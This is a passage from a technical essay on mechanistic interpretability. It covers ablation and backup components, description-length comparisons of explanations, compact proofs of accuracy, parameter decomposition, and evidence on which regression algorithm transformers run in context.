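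Uneven repair can make part of an algorithm look like a heuristic. Suppose a column adder computes the units carry in one component, and when that component is removed, a backup produces the carry on 80% of the sums that need it. About 45% of random sums have a units carry, so removing the main component causes errors on 0.45 × 0.20, or 9%, of all random sums. Those errors may be concentrated on particular combinations of digits, as they would be if the investigator had removed a rule for those combinations. Removing both components causes errors on every sum with a units carry.

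Self-repair is less of a problem for an investigator who only wants to know which components belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that some components matter so much more than others that they stand out even after partial repair. But components near the threshold for inclusion can still be misclassified, and an investigator who wants to know whether a decline is graceful or catastrophic needs to know the size of the effect.

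### How heuristics can look like an algorithm

The opposite mistake occurs when many heuristics share an early component. Suppose all the rules for addition receive the second number from a single head, which copies it to the end of the text. Removing that head ruins every answer, even though the head does no arithmetic and the later rules have no fixed order. The collapse shows only that the answers depend on the head.

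Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on indirect object identification when they removed any single MLP layer except the first. Many unrelated computations may depend on that layer because it is so close to the input, so its importance is poor evidence for the three-step algorithm they proposed. Removing all the later MLP layers together also made the model fail at the task, even though none of them was essential by itself.

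An interchange intervention can distinguish a head that copies a number from one that computes a carry. The intervention replaces the head's activation on one sum with its activation on another. If the head copies the second number, the answer should become the original first number plus the other sum's second number. If it holds the units carry, the answer should change by ten, or not at all when the two sums have the same carry. Testing the head on other tasks also helps, because a head that only supplies numbers is probably needed for subtraction and comparison too.

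### Removing backups too

One remedy for self-repair is to remove the suspected backup together with the main component. The *interaction* between components A and B is the damage from removing both, minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If removing A does 0.6 logits of damage, removing B does none and removing both does 2, the interaction is 1.4. Gong and colleagues found that, on indirect object identification, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

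Comparisons between removing parts one at a time and removing them together should use logits rather than accuracy. In the example with ten rules, removing any one of four rules leaves accuracy at 100%, and removing all four reduces it to zero, so the rules appear to be backups for one another. In logits, the effect of removing all four is exactly four times the effect of removing one, so the rules don't interact.

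Backups are hard to find in an intact network because they may do little there. Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect with and without the name movers, then ranked the heads by how much their effect grew when the name movers were removed. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. To check that they weren't just finding heads that matter in any damaged network, they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the figure fell to about 40%.

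A circuit can score high on faithfulness even if it is missing a backup. If two parallel circuits can each solve the task, either one is enough to reproduce the network's answers. In GPT-2 small, the correct answer led by an average of 3.56 logits. Wang and colleagues' full circuit came within 0.46 logits of this, but a simpler version, without the backups or the heads that lower the correct answer's logit, came within 0.1. The researchers therefore proposed testing *completeness* by removing the same components from the circuit and the full network and checking that the two still perform alike.

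The 26 heads can be removed in about 67 million possible combinations, so only a few could be tested. Removing random sets and whole groups of similar heads produced no large differences between the full circuit and the network. A search for the worst cases then found sets whose removal left the two up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original lead. The circuit was evidently still incomplete, even with the known backups included.

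### Freezing later components

Another remedy is to remove a component and hold the suspected backups at their original activations, so they can't respond. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight documented backups, and the lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. It fell by 0.90 when they instead froze the eight heads that ranked highest in their own search, and by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread, when they froze random sets of eight. Investigators can also freeze the divisor used in layer normalization. With it frozen, the backups retained about 80% of the growth in their effect, so rescaling was not the main reason they appeared important.

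Freezing every later component hides any effect the removed component has through them. Only its direct effect remains, which is close to zero for a component that serves to pass information to others. In the model McGrath and colleagues studied, the early layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, but removing them did a lot of damage. In the circuit for indirect object identification, the heads that detect the repeated name would also seem useless if the heads that rely on them were frozen.

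### Sorting the errors by input

An investigator can also use the candidate algorithm to predict which inputs the network should get wrong when a component is removed. If the component is supposed to compute the units carry, the investigator can separate sums with a units carry from those without one before looking at any errors. In the earlier example with a backup, removing the main component spoils 20% of the sums with a units carry and none of the others. This contrast suggests what the component does, even though overall accuracy falls by only 9 percentage points. Removing the backup as well spoils all the sums with a units carry and still none of the others.

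The same result could come from removing a large group of heuristics that each handle a few carries. To tell the two explanations apart, the investigator has to remove smaller groups and see whether each loss affects all carries or only certain pairs of digits. The investigator can also start from the heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues did when they ablated arithmetic neurons according to the type of rule each neuron followed.

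### Prompts that decide the result

Consider a column adder with no backups, in which one component has an activation of 1 if there is a units carry and 0 if there isn't. Later layers add the carry if the value is above 0.5. Mean ablation can make this component look essential or useless, depending on which sums the investigator uses to calculate the average and which to test the network:

| Sums tested | Sums averaged | Replacement value | Accuracy after ablation |
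|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.45 | 55% |
| All with a units carry | The same sums | 1 | 100% |
| All with a units carry | Random | 0.45 | 0% |
| All without a units carry | Random | 0.45 | 100% |
| All without a units carry | All with a units carry | 1 | 0% |

In the second row, the average still contains the information the investigator meant to remove. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over three-name sentences. They also calculated a separate average for each sentence template, because a single average across templates would have mixed names with verbs and other words at a given position, and the ablation would have removed grammatical information too.

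The choice of test inputs can also make a heuristic look like a bottleneck. One of the rules for 347 + 285 applied only when the first number was in the 340s and the second in the 280s. If every test sum fits this pattern, removing the rule could make all the answers wrong, and the network would seem to depend on a single essential step. Among random pairs of numbers up to 999, the rule applies to one sum in 10,000, so removing it would barely change the network's accuracy.

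## Measuring the length of an explanation against the inputs it covers

A rule that applies to one sum in 10,000 explains very little of what a network does, so a full account of a bag of heuristics has to list many rules. Column addition, by contrast, can be described in a short paragraph. Investigators can use this difference as a test by writing each explanation in a fixed code and counting the bits.

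Leaving things out makes any explanation shorter, so the count has two parts:

*L* = *L*(explanation) + *L*(outputs | explanation)

An explanation's *description length* is the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to correct it, by listing the inputs on which it is wrong and the network's outputs there. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total. An explanation's *coverage* is the share of the stated domain on which it predicts the network's output without corrections. It has to predict the output even when the network is wrong, so if the network answers 622 to 347 + 285 instead of 632, the explanation has to predict 622.

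### Three explanations of three-digit addition

Suppose a network correctly adds any two numbers from 0 to 999. We can compare three explanations of its outputs, using an invented code with round numbers.

The first explanation is a lookup table, measured in the same way as the table for modular addition. There are 1,999 possible sums, so each answer takes log₂ 1,999, or about 10.97, bits, and the table for a million pairs takes about 11 million bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the same calculation to find how many bits it takes to memorize random labels.

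The second is column addition. Each of the hundred sums of two single digits lies between 0 and 18, so it takes 4.25 bits to specify, or 425 bits for all of them. The ten instructions for working through the columns take 40 bits each, which adds another 400 bits.

The third is a set of 3,200 rules at 40 bits each, which predicts the wrong answer for 5% of the pairs. Marking which pairs are exceptions takes about *N* × *H*(*p*) bits, where *N* is the number of pairs, *p* is the share of exceptions and *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). When *p* is 5%, *H*(*p*) is 0.286. Listing the answers for the 50,000 exceptions takes another 10.97 bits each.

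| Explanation | Stating it | Marking exceptions | Answers for exceptions | Total bits | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.0 million | 0 | 0 | 11.0 million | 100% |
| 3,200 rules | 128,000 | 286,000 | 548,000 | 962,000 | 95% |
| Column addition | 825 | 0 | 0 | 825 | 100% |

Exceptions make up 87% of the length of the rule-based explanation. Listing them would take just as many bits in an explanation based on an algorithm. If another network added column by column but gave arbitrary wrong answers to 5% of the sums, the column-addition explanation would be 835,000 bits long, not much shorter than the rule-based one.

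Finding a pattern in the errors shortens the explanation. Suppose every error is a failure to carry from the units column. Only 450,000 pairs require that carry, and marking 50,000 of them takes 226,000 bits. The wrong answers need no additional bits, because each is exactly ten too low. The total falls to about 227,000 bits.

### How the length grows

The total length for a single domain size depends heavily on details of the encoding, such as the 40 bits for each rule, but how fast it grows with the domain depends on them much less. In the next table, the number of rules increases tenfold with each extra digit, and the rules still fail on 5% of pairs.

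| Largest number | Pairs | Lookup table, bits | Rules, bits | Column addition, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10,000 | 76,000 | 19,000 | 825 |
| 999 | 1 million | 11.0 million | 962,000 | 825 |
| 9,999 | 100 million | 1.43 billion | 101 million | 825 |

From the first row to the last, the lookup table grows about 19,000-fold and the rules about 5,000-fold, while column addition stays the same length. Doubling the bits counted for each instruction would raise column addition's total to 1,225 bits, but that total would still be the same in every row.

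The rules grow more slowly than the table at first because they start with relatively few exceptions to list. In the last row, the exceptions account for almost all of the rules' total length, which from there grows nearly in proportion to the number of pairs. Any explanation with a fixed error rate eventually behaves this way. A set of rules could keep growing more slowly than a table only if its error rate kept falling as the numbers got longer.

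### Why the outputs are not enough

The column-addition explanation would also score best if the network had memorized a million correct sums, because the network's outputs would be the same. A short description of correct outputs therefore shows only that the task has a short solution.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities it posits, its length in bits, and its *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that these measures may rank explanations differently. The addition table has a million rows and takes 11 million bits to write out, but a short program that adds every pair can print it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is about the same as that of column addition. The number of entities it posits depends on whether the whole table or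 each row counts as an entity.

The explanation therefore has to account for the network's internal workings as well as its outputs. One way to test this is to have it also predict the results of interchange interventions, which swap activations between runs on different inputs. If the network looks up whole sums, an explanation based on column addition would mispredict the results of many swaps, and each error would add to the explanation's description length.

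Another approach measures how much a network learned in training without interpreting the network's workings. The investigator reveals the training answers one at a time, using a network trained on the earlier answers to predict each new one. If the network gives the right answer probability *p*, encoding that answer takes −log₂ *p* bits. The *regret* is the total number of bits for all the answers minus the total when the final network predicts the same answers. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the regret can serve as an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, in a code suited to the weights this training procedure tends to produce.

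The regret keeps growing when a network can only memorize, because each new answer takes as many bits to encode as a guess, but a network that learns a general rule soon needs almost no bits for new answers. However, low regret, like high accuracy on held-out inputs, can't distinguish an algorithm from a large set of heuristics.

### Proofs about a network's accuracy

Mathematical proofs give a measure of length that depends directly on the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. They averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

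The networks solve the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. Even if the other three numbers are each one below the largest, the largest gets about 53% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

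A proof in this setting is a program that calculates a number from a network's weights, plus a general argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a network gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The general argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The longest proof consists of running the network on every input. A shorter one checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. To cover (12, 50, 7, 31), it checks inputs that keep 50 as the largest and 31 as the last but use only 12s or only 7s for the remaining numbers. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on all of these simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original. The shorter proof also calculates the effects of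 tokens and positions in advance instead of rerunning the whole network.

Still shorter proofs group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the network receives the most harmful one. They also assess some parts of the network separately, which can be needlessly pessimistic. Suppose one part changes the right answer's lead by +10 or −10, and another by −9 whenever the first gives +10 and by +9 whenever it gives −10. The true total is never below −1, but a proof that considers each part separately has to allow for −19. Grouping the terms that vary together avoids this. In one of the shorter proofs, leaving out this step halved the guarantee:

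| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 0.70 | 2¹³ |
| The same, without grouping related terms | 2²¹ | 0.35 | 2¹³ |

The *unexplained dimensionality* in the last column is roughly how many separate numbers a proof has to look up because it doesn't explain how they arise. The brute-force proof treats the network as an unknown function that assigns 64 scores to each of 64⁴ inputs, for a total of 64⁵, or 2³⁰, numbers. The second proof needs three 64 × 64 tables and two 64 × 4 tables, which hold 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴. Explaining how those tables arise would reduce the count further.

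Gross and colleagues also trained networks on longer lists, where the difference in growth becomes very large:

| Numbers in the list | Operations, every input | Operations, at most three different numbers | Guaranteed accuracy of the shorter proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 0.941 |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 0.914 |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 0.884 |

The shorter proof took less than two minutes for lists of 20 numbers. Its unexplained dimensionality stayed at about 2¹⁴ for every list length, just as the description of column addition stays the same for longer numbers. A network that used unrelated rules for different combinations of numbers would need a separate check for each rule. However, each list length required newly trained networks, as did each modulus in modular addition.

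The guarantees are averages over equally likely inputs. Gross and colleagues note that an investigator can reweight the cases for another task distribution, though the guarantee may be poor if the proof is weakest on the common inputs.

### Why noise weakens short proofs

The proof with a guarantee of 0.70 shows that the networks get at least 70% of inputs right, though their actual accuracy may be higher. The proof has to assume that the parts the explanation omits take the values that lower accuracy the most. Gross and colleagues call this a *pessimal ablation*.

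Assuming the worst case can greatly overstate the combined effect of small errors. If a hundred small effects each change a score by +1 or −1 at random, their total is typically around 10, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem with the attention scores, which the network calculates by multiplying several matrices. Almost all the variation in the final scores follows a single pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so approximating the scores by this pattern causes little error. But approximating each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound orders of magnitude too large, which makes the accuracy guarantee useless.

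They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, even a network that runs a simple algorithm may have no short proof with a good guarantee. Replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour might help, but the estimates would not be proofs.

The tightness of the guarantee still provides some information about the explanation. When Gross and colleagues applied the same kind of proof to all 151 networks, those whose attention scores came closer to a single pattern tended to get better guarantees. Closeness to a single pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantees in the clearest case. Across different kinds of proof, however, proofs that relied on more understanding of the network were shorter but gave weaker guarantees, because they simplified the network more. Comparing two explanations by proof length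 alone or by guarantee alone is therefore misleading.

Later work applied the method to harder cases. Earlier accounts of modular addition described what the MLP computes but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained how, with a formal proof. Researchers have also used proofs to compare rival accounts of networks trained on groups.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes deriving them from a *sparse crosscoder*, a tool that redescribes a network's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. A general procedure for doing this would work on any model that has a crosscoder. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi considered compact proofs promising but noted that nobody yet knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

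### Splitting a network's weights into simple parts

Compact proofs start from an existing explanation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use description length to search for one. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all of a network's weights as one list of numbers and writes it as a sum of several lists, called *parameter components*. A component can involve many neurons and more than one layer.

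The method adjusts the components to meet three goals:

1. Together, they add up to the original weights.
2. On any one input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output.
3. Each component is as simple as possible, which means that it uses few independent directions and few layers.

To choose which components to keep on a given input, the method estimates how much each one affects the output, because testing every combination would take far too long.

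Braun and colleagues tried this on small networks for which they knew what the parts should be. One network had to compute an approximation to *x* + max(*x*, 0) separately for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to help with several inputs. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions. To check these components, the researchers removed half of them at a time. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they removed those too. Some components also computed part of the function for a second input, and this was more common when the researchers split the 50 neurons across two layers.

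The method was also sensitive to its settings. On one very small network, it worked only after the researchers changed how it estimated each component's effect. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists several problems that made the original method hard to use and proposes a replacement. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces another version, adversarial parameter decomposition, for language models.

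In principle, the components could help distinguish an algorithm from a collection of heuristics. Heuristics should produce many components that are each active on a few inputs, while an algorithm should produce a few that are active wherever their step is needed. But the 100 functions in Braun and colleagues' test were independent, so there was no sequence of steps for the method to find. Column addition would probably be harder because its main steps run on almost every sum, so favoring few components per input does little to separate them.

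### Counting the connections as well as the parts

A decomposition into many simple parts may still be hard to understand if the connections between them are complicated. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, therefore define a *compositional description length* that includes the connections:

*L* = *L*(diagram) + Σ *L*(part) + *L*(interpretation)

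The diagram shows how the parts connect, and the sum covers the contents of each part. The third term is the length of the description needed to relate the parts to concepts a person understands. An investigator can calculate the first two terms from the model, but the third depends on the reader.

Gauderis and colleagues also change the two-part code. They recommend deciding in advance how much error to allow, then looking for the shortest explanation within that limit. In ordinary statistics, it makes sense to trade errors off against the length of the model because errors in the data may be noise. Someone explaining a network has its exact weights, so that reason doesn't apply.

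They illustrate the calculation with a linear classifier that uses 64 input features to identify one of two animals and one of two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or connecting line in the diagram takes 16. The first three rows are theirs, and the last is the result of the same counting for a further simplification.

| Description | Diagram, bits | Weights, bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
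| One large matrix | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| An intermediate step that feeds both answers | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Separate routes for animal and colour | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |
| Separate routes, with the two animal steps merged | 112 | 1,024 | 1,136 |

Separating animal from colour makes the description shorter and easier to understand. The last simplification multiplies the two matrices on the animal route into one, which is possible because the classifier is linear. This saves another 608 bits, but the description then omits an intermediate step that the network contains.

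The shortest description of what a network computes can omit part of how the network computes it. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that if a description only has to match the network's overall output, some of the network's components may have no counterpart in it. To learn the steps, an investigator has to require the description to match the network at each one, which usually makes the description longer.

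They also argue that compression tends to produce parts people can understand, because a successful network probably relies on some of the same regularities as people. This is a conjecture, and they don't assume it in their proofs. A shorter description could still consist of parts that make no sense to anyone.

### Choices that change the result

All of these measures depend on the language the explanation is written in. For example, the remainder version of Euclid's method that Seiller discusses is shorter than the subtraction version only because taking a remainder counts as a single instruction. Column addition's outputs would take a few dozen bits to describe in a language with a built-in instruction for addition, and the Clock would have a shorter description in a language with built-in sines and cosines.

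Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. This number doesn't grow with the domain, which is another reason to measure how an explanation's length grows as the domain does. The choice of language can still change which of two short explanations is shorter. Someone could invent a language with a one-bit symbol for their preferred set of 3,200 rules, so investigators should choose the language before comparing explanations.

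The length of the explanation also depends on how much error is allowed. If 95% coverage is enough, the rules need no corrections and take 128,000 bits instead of 962,000. If the answer only has to be within 9 of the network's, it is enough to round each number down to a multiple of ten, add them, and add 9. This gives 629 for 347 + 285, where the network answers 632. Such an explanation can't show how the network calculates the last digit or whether it carries from the units column.

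The domain is the easiest choice to abuse, because leaving out inputs that don't fit shortens any explanation. Without the 50,000 exceptions, the set of rules would have 100% coverage and take only 128,000 bits. But an investigator who has to state exactly which pairs are missing would still need the 286,000 bits that mark them, and would save only the 548,000 bits for their answers.

This accounting doesn't help when the omitted inputs are easy to describe. For example, "sums without carries" takes very few bits to state, but it excludes 83% of the pairs of numbers up to 999. Suppose a network adds column by column when there are no carries and relies on thousands of rules when there are. "Add each column separately" would then be a very short explanation that covers 100% of the restricted domain, though its coverage of the original domain could be as low as 17%.

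## Do transformers run a known learning algorithm when they do regression in context?

For most tasks, investigators have to invent candidate algorithms before they can test them. Candidates are easier to find for regression because statisticians have already described several short procedures for it.

The prompt contains pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule, followed by a new x whose y the network must predict. Each x is usually a list of *d* numbers. The rule multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results, so y = w·x, where w is the list of coefficients. Every prompt has its own w. The network's weights stay fixed while it reads the prompt, so anything it works out about w exists only in its activations. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

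In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights on 32 million random prompts, in which each x had 20 numbers. After 40 examples in a prompt, its average error was 0.0006, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that networks like this are *mesa-optimizers*, trained networks that run an optimization procedure of their own.

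### Five candidate procedures

Let X be the table of example inputs, one row per example, and y the list of outputs. Most of the procedures use two summaries of the prompt. S = XᵀX describes how the inputs are spread out, and Xᵀy describes how they vary with the outputs. If each x is a single number, the summaries are Σx² and Σxy, and w is a slope.

The last two columns give the slope that each procedure finds for the outputs y = (1, 3).

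| Procedure | Formula | Slope for x = (1, 2) | Slope for x = (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | w = S⁻¹Xᵀy | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.25 | w = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy | 1.33 | 0.69 |
| Gradient descent, one step of size η = 0.2 from zero | w ← w + ηXᵀ(y − Xw) | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Newton's iteration, three rounds | M ← 2M − MSM, then w = MXᵀy | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Average over two stored slopes, 1 and 2 | w = Σ*pᵢwᵢ*, with *pᵢ* larger the better *wᵢ* fits | 1.12 | 1.00 |

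Least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors on the examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients, which helps when the outputs are noisy. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the coefficients in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Newton's iteration repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of S. In the table, M starts at half the true inverse. The last procedure, which is the closest of the five to a lookup table, stores the coefficients of its training tasks and averages them with weights *pᵢ* proportional to exp(−Σ(y − *wᵢ*·x)²/2σ²), where σ² is the noise variance, here 0.25.

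For x = (1, 2), Σxy is 7 and Σx² is 5. Least squares gives a slope of 7/5, or 1.4, and one gradient step with step size 0.2 gives 0.2 × 7, which is also 1.4. The slopes match only because the step size equals 1/Σx². Both procedures then predict the same y for every new x, so no test that uses this set of examples can distinguish them. Doubling the example inputs while keeping their y values fixed raises Σxy to 14 and Σx² to 20. Least squares then gives the correct slope, 0.7, which is half the original, but the gradient step doubles its slope to 2.8.

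### How much a match in outputs proves

In the experiment by Garg and colleagues, least squares is exact from 20 examples onwards. The transformer's error was 0.02 at that point and kept falling. One of the simple methods they compared it with, which multiplies each x by its y and averages the results, did far worse. This method amounts to one gradient step from zero. For inputs like theirs, even the best step size would leave an average error of about 0.34 with 40 examples, so this network isn't taking a single plain gradient step. With 2,100 examples, that error would fall to 0.01, so a test that used only very long prompts would have made one gradient step look like a good explanation.

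Short prompts are more informative because, with fewer examples than coefficients, many values of w fit perfectly and different procedures give different ones. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained a 16-layer transformer on problems with eight coefficients. For almost any number of examples, its predictions stayed close to those of least squares, which gives the smallest w that fits. When they trained networks on noisy outputs, ridge regression matched the networks' predictions best, with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients.

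With that value of λ, ridge regression has the lowest possible average error on these prompts. Training rewards low average error, so any network that trains well enough will match ridge regression here, whatever steps it takes. The match is therefore good evidence that the network computes the same function as ridge regression on these prompts, but poor evidence about which algorithm it uses to do so.

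Networks too small to reach the best answer are more informative. Akyürek and colleagues found that a one-layer network behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more behaved most like least squares. As in any such comparison, the networks may use a procedure that was not among the candidates.

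Matching an algorithm's average error is even weaker evidence that a network runs that algorithm. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time. Its average error was close to that of Newton's iteration after five rounds. But the LSTM did better on examples it had seen recently than on earlier ones, while Newton's iteration treated them all alike.

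### Stretching the inputs

Garg and colleagues tested their network on prompts unlike those it was trained on. In one experiment, they multiplied either the hidden coefficients or the inputs by a constant. Least squares would have an error of zero in every cell of this table, which gives the network's error after 40 examples:

| Multiplied by | Coefficients | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
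| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Changing the coefficients does little to distinguish the candidate algorithms. If every y doubles, the predictions of least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent and Newton's iteration all double. Only the average over stored tasks differs, because it can't go outside the range of its stored coefficients.

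Changing the inputs does distinguish some of the algorithms, as in the example with slopes of 0.7 and 2.8. The network's large errors show that it doesn't perform least squares at every scale. But they don't show that it uses gradient descent, because Newton's iteration can fail in the same way. Fu and colleagues describe how a transformer could run Newton's iteration from the starting value M = αS, with the constant α built into the weights. The iteration diverges if α times the square of S's largest eigenvalue exceeds 2, and tripling the inputs multiplies that product by 81.

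Other changes reduced the network's accuracy less. When Garg and colleagues added noise to the outputs, the network's error rose near 20 examples and then fell. Least squares shows the same unusual pattern, so this match is better evidence than a match on easy prompts. The network also stayed accurate when all the inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace.

The network of Garg and colleagues had trained only on evenly spread inputs. On inputs spread much more widely in some directions than in others, it matched least squares up to 10 examples and then stopped improving. Fu and colleagues report good performance on inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the rest, but they drew their training and test prompts from the same distribution. Training can evidently produce a network that handles uneven inputs, but this doesn't mean that a network trained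 on even ones has a method that covers both.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

The strongest evidence about the algorithm's steps comes from a very simple network. Von Oswald and colleagues used *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax that normally turns an attention head's scores into positive weights adding up to 1. They also put each x and its y into a single token.

One gradient step from zero gives w = ηΣyⱼxⱼ. The prediction for a new input x is therefore

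w·x = η Σ yⱼ(xⱼ·x)

A linear attention head can compute this directly. It scores each example by the product xⱼ·x, multiplies the score by yⱼ, adds up the results and scales the total by η. In the earlier example, with a new x of 3, the head computes 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 3 × 6), or 4.2, which is 1.4 × 3.

The researchers trained a one-layer network on problems with ten coefficients and compared it with this construction on 10,000 new tasks. The predictions agreed almost perfectly, but they pointed out that the algorithms could still differ, so they ran three more tests:

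1. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights closely matched the constructed ones. A network with the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well.
2. When the researchers changed the scale of the inputs, the network's error rose exactly as that of gradient descent did.
3. When they applied the layer repeatedly, with the step size reduced in both, its error fell at the same rate as that of gradient descent. The network had been trained to apply it only once.

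The second test supports the explanation even though the network did regression poorly on it. One step of fixed size gives good answers only on inputs of the right scale, and the network had the same weakness. The network does implement a known procedure, but that procedure isn't a general algorithm for regression.

A single linear layer also has few alternatives to a gradient step, because its prediction is always a sum, over the examples, of simple products with the new x. Training mostly has to find the right scaling. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training produces one gradient step under a certain condition on the data, but that in general the trained transformer doesn't perform plain gradient descent.

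With more layers, the networks of von Oswald and colleagues did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A variant called GD++ matched the networks much better. Before each step, it shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are most spread out. For example, if S is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, shrinking with a strength of 0.1 changes these values to 1.44 and 0.81. The spread is then more even, so one step size suits both directions better.

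For a two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers, the trained weights could again be averaged with the constructed ones. For a five-layer network with separate weights for each layer, the researchers had to tune ten extra values to get a close match in predictions, and averaging the weights then increased the error. There is therefore good evidence that the five-layer network behaves like GD++, but weaker evidence that it implements GD++. Networks with softmax attention also matched the construction less closely.

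### Counting steps per layer

Researchers can't simply compare the weights of a standard deep transformer with a construction, so Fu and colleagues looked at how the prediction improves from layer to layer. They trained a 12-layer network on the task of Garg and colleagues, froze it, and fitted a new final readout to each layer so that every layer produced a prediction. For each layer, they found the number of gradient steps and the number of Newton iterations whose errors were most similar to the layer's.

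From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some individual layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

The example with x = (1, 2) shows why the two counts differ so much. Suppose gradient descent uses steps of 0.1 and Newton's iteration starts from M = 0.1. Newton's iteration then begins with a slope of 0.7, the same as gradient descent after one step. Its next three slopes are 1.05, 1.31 and 1.39, which gradient descent reaches after 2, 4 and 8 steps. In general, when the starts match, *k* Newton iterations give exactly the same coefficients as 2ᵏ gradient steps.

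A single layer's prediction therefore can't distinguish Newton's iteration from gradient descent, because some number of gradient steps may fit it just as well. The evidence comes from how quickly the predictions improve across layers. On the unevenly spread inputs, the network's final predictions matched 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to match them. A network that performed one gradient step per layer would have completed only 12 steps by its last layer.

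This is convincing evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but it doesn't show that the network uses Newton's iteration specifically. Another method, BFGS, also progressed in step with the layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some *second-order* method, which accounts for how quickly the gradient changes. They also cite later work reporting that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's iteration. Their disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is partly about terminology, because GD++ also corrects for uneven spread.

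### What probes can read, and what a swap could test

Akyürek and colleagues used probes to look for intermediate values in networks trained on problems with four coefficients. Xᵀy became readable at around layer 7 and the least-squares solution at around layer 12, the order one would expect if the network used the first to compute the second. As a control, they trained a network on prompts that all had the same w, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes recovered Xᵀy much less well from that network.

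Decoding Xᵀy and the least-squares solution with probes does little to distinguish the candidate algorithms. Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent and Newton's iteration all use Xᵀy, and the last two approach the least-squares solution if run long enough. The most accurate probes were also small neural networks rather than linear maps, so they may have done some of the calculation themselves.

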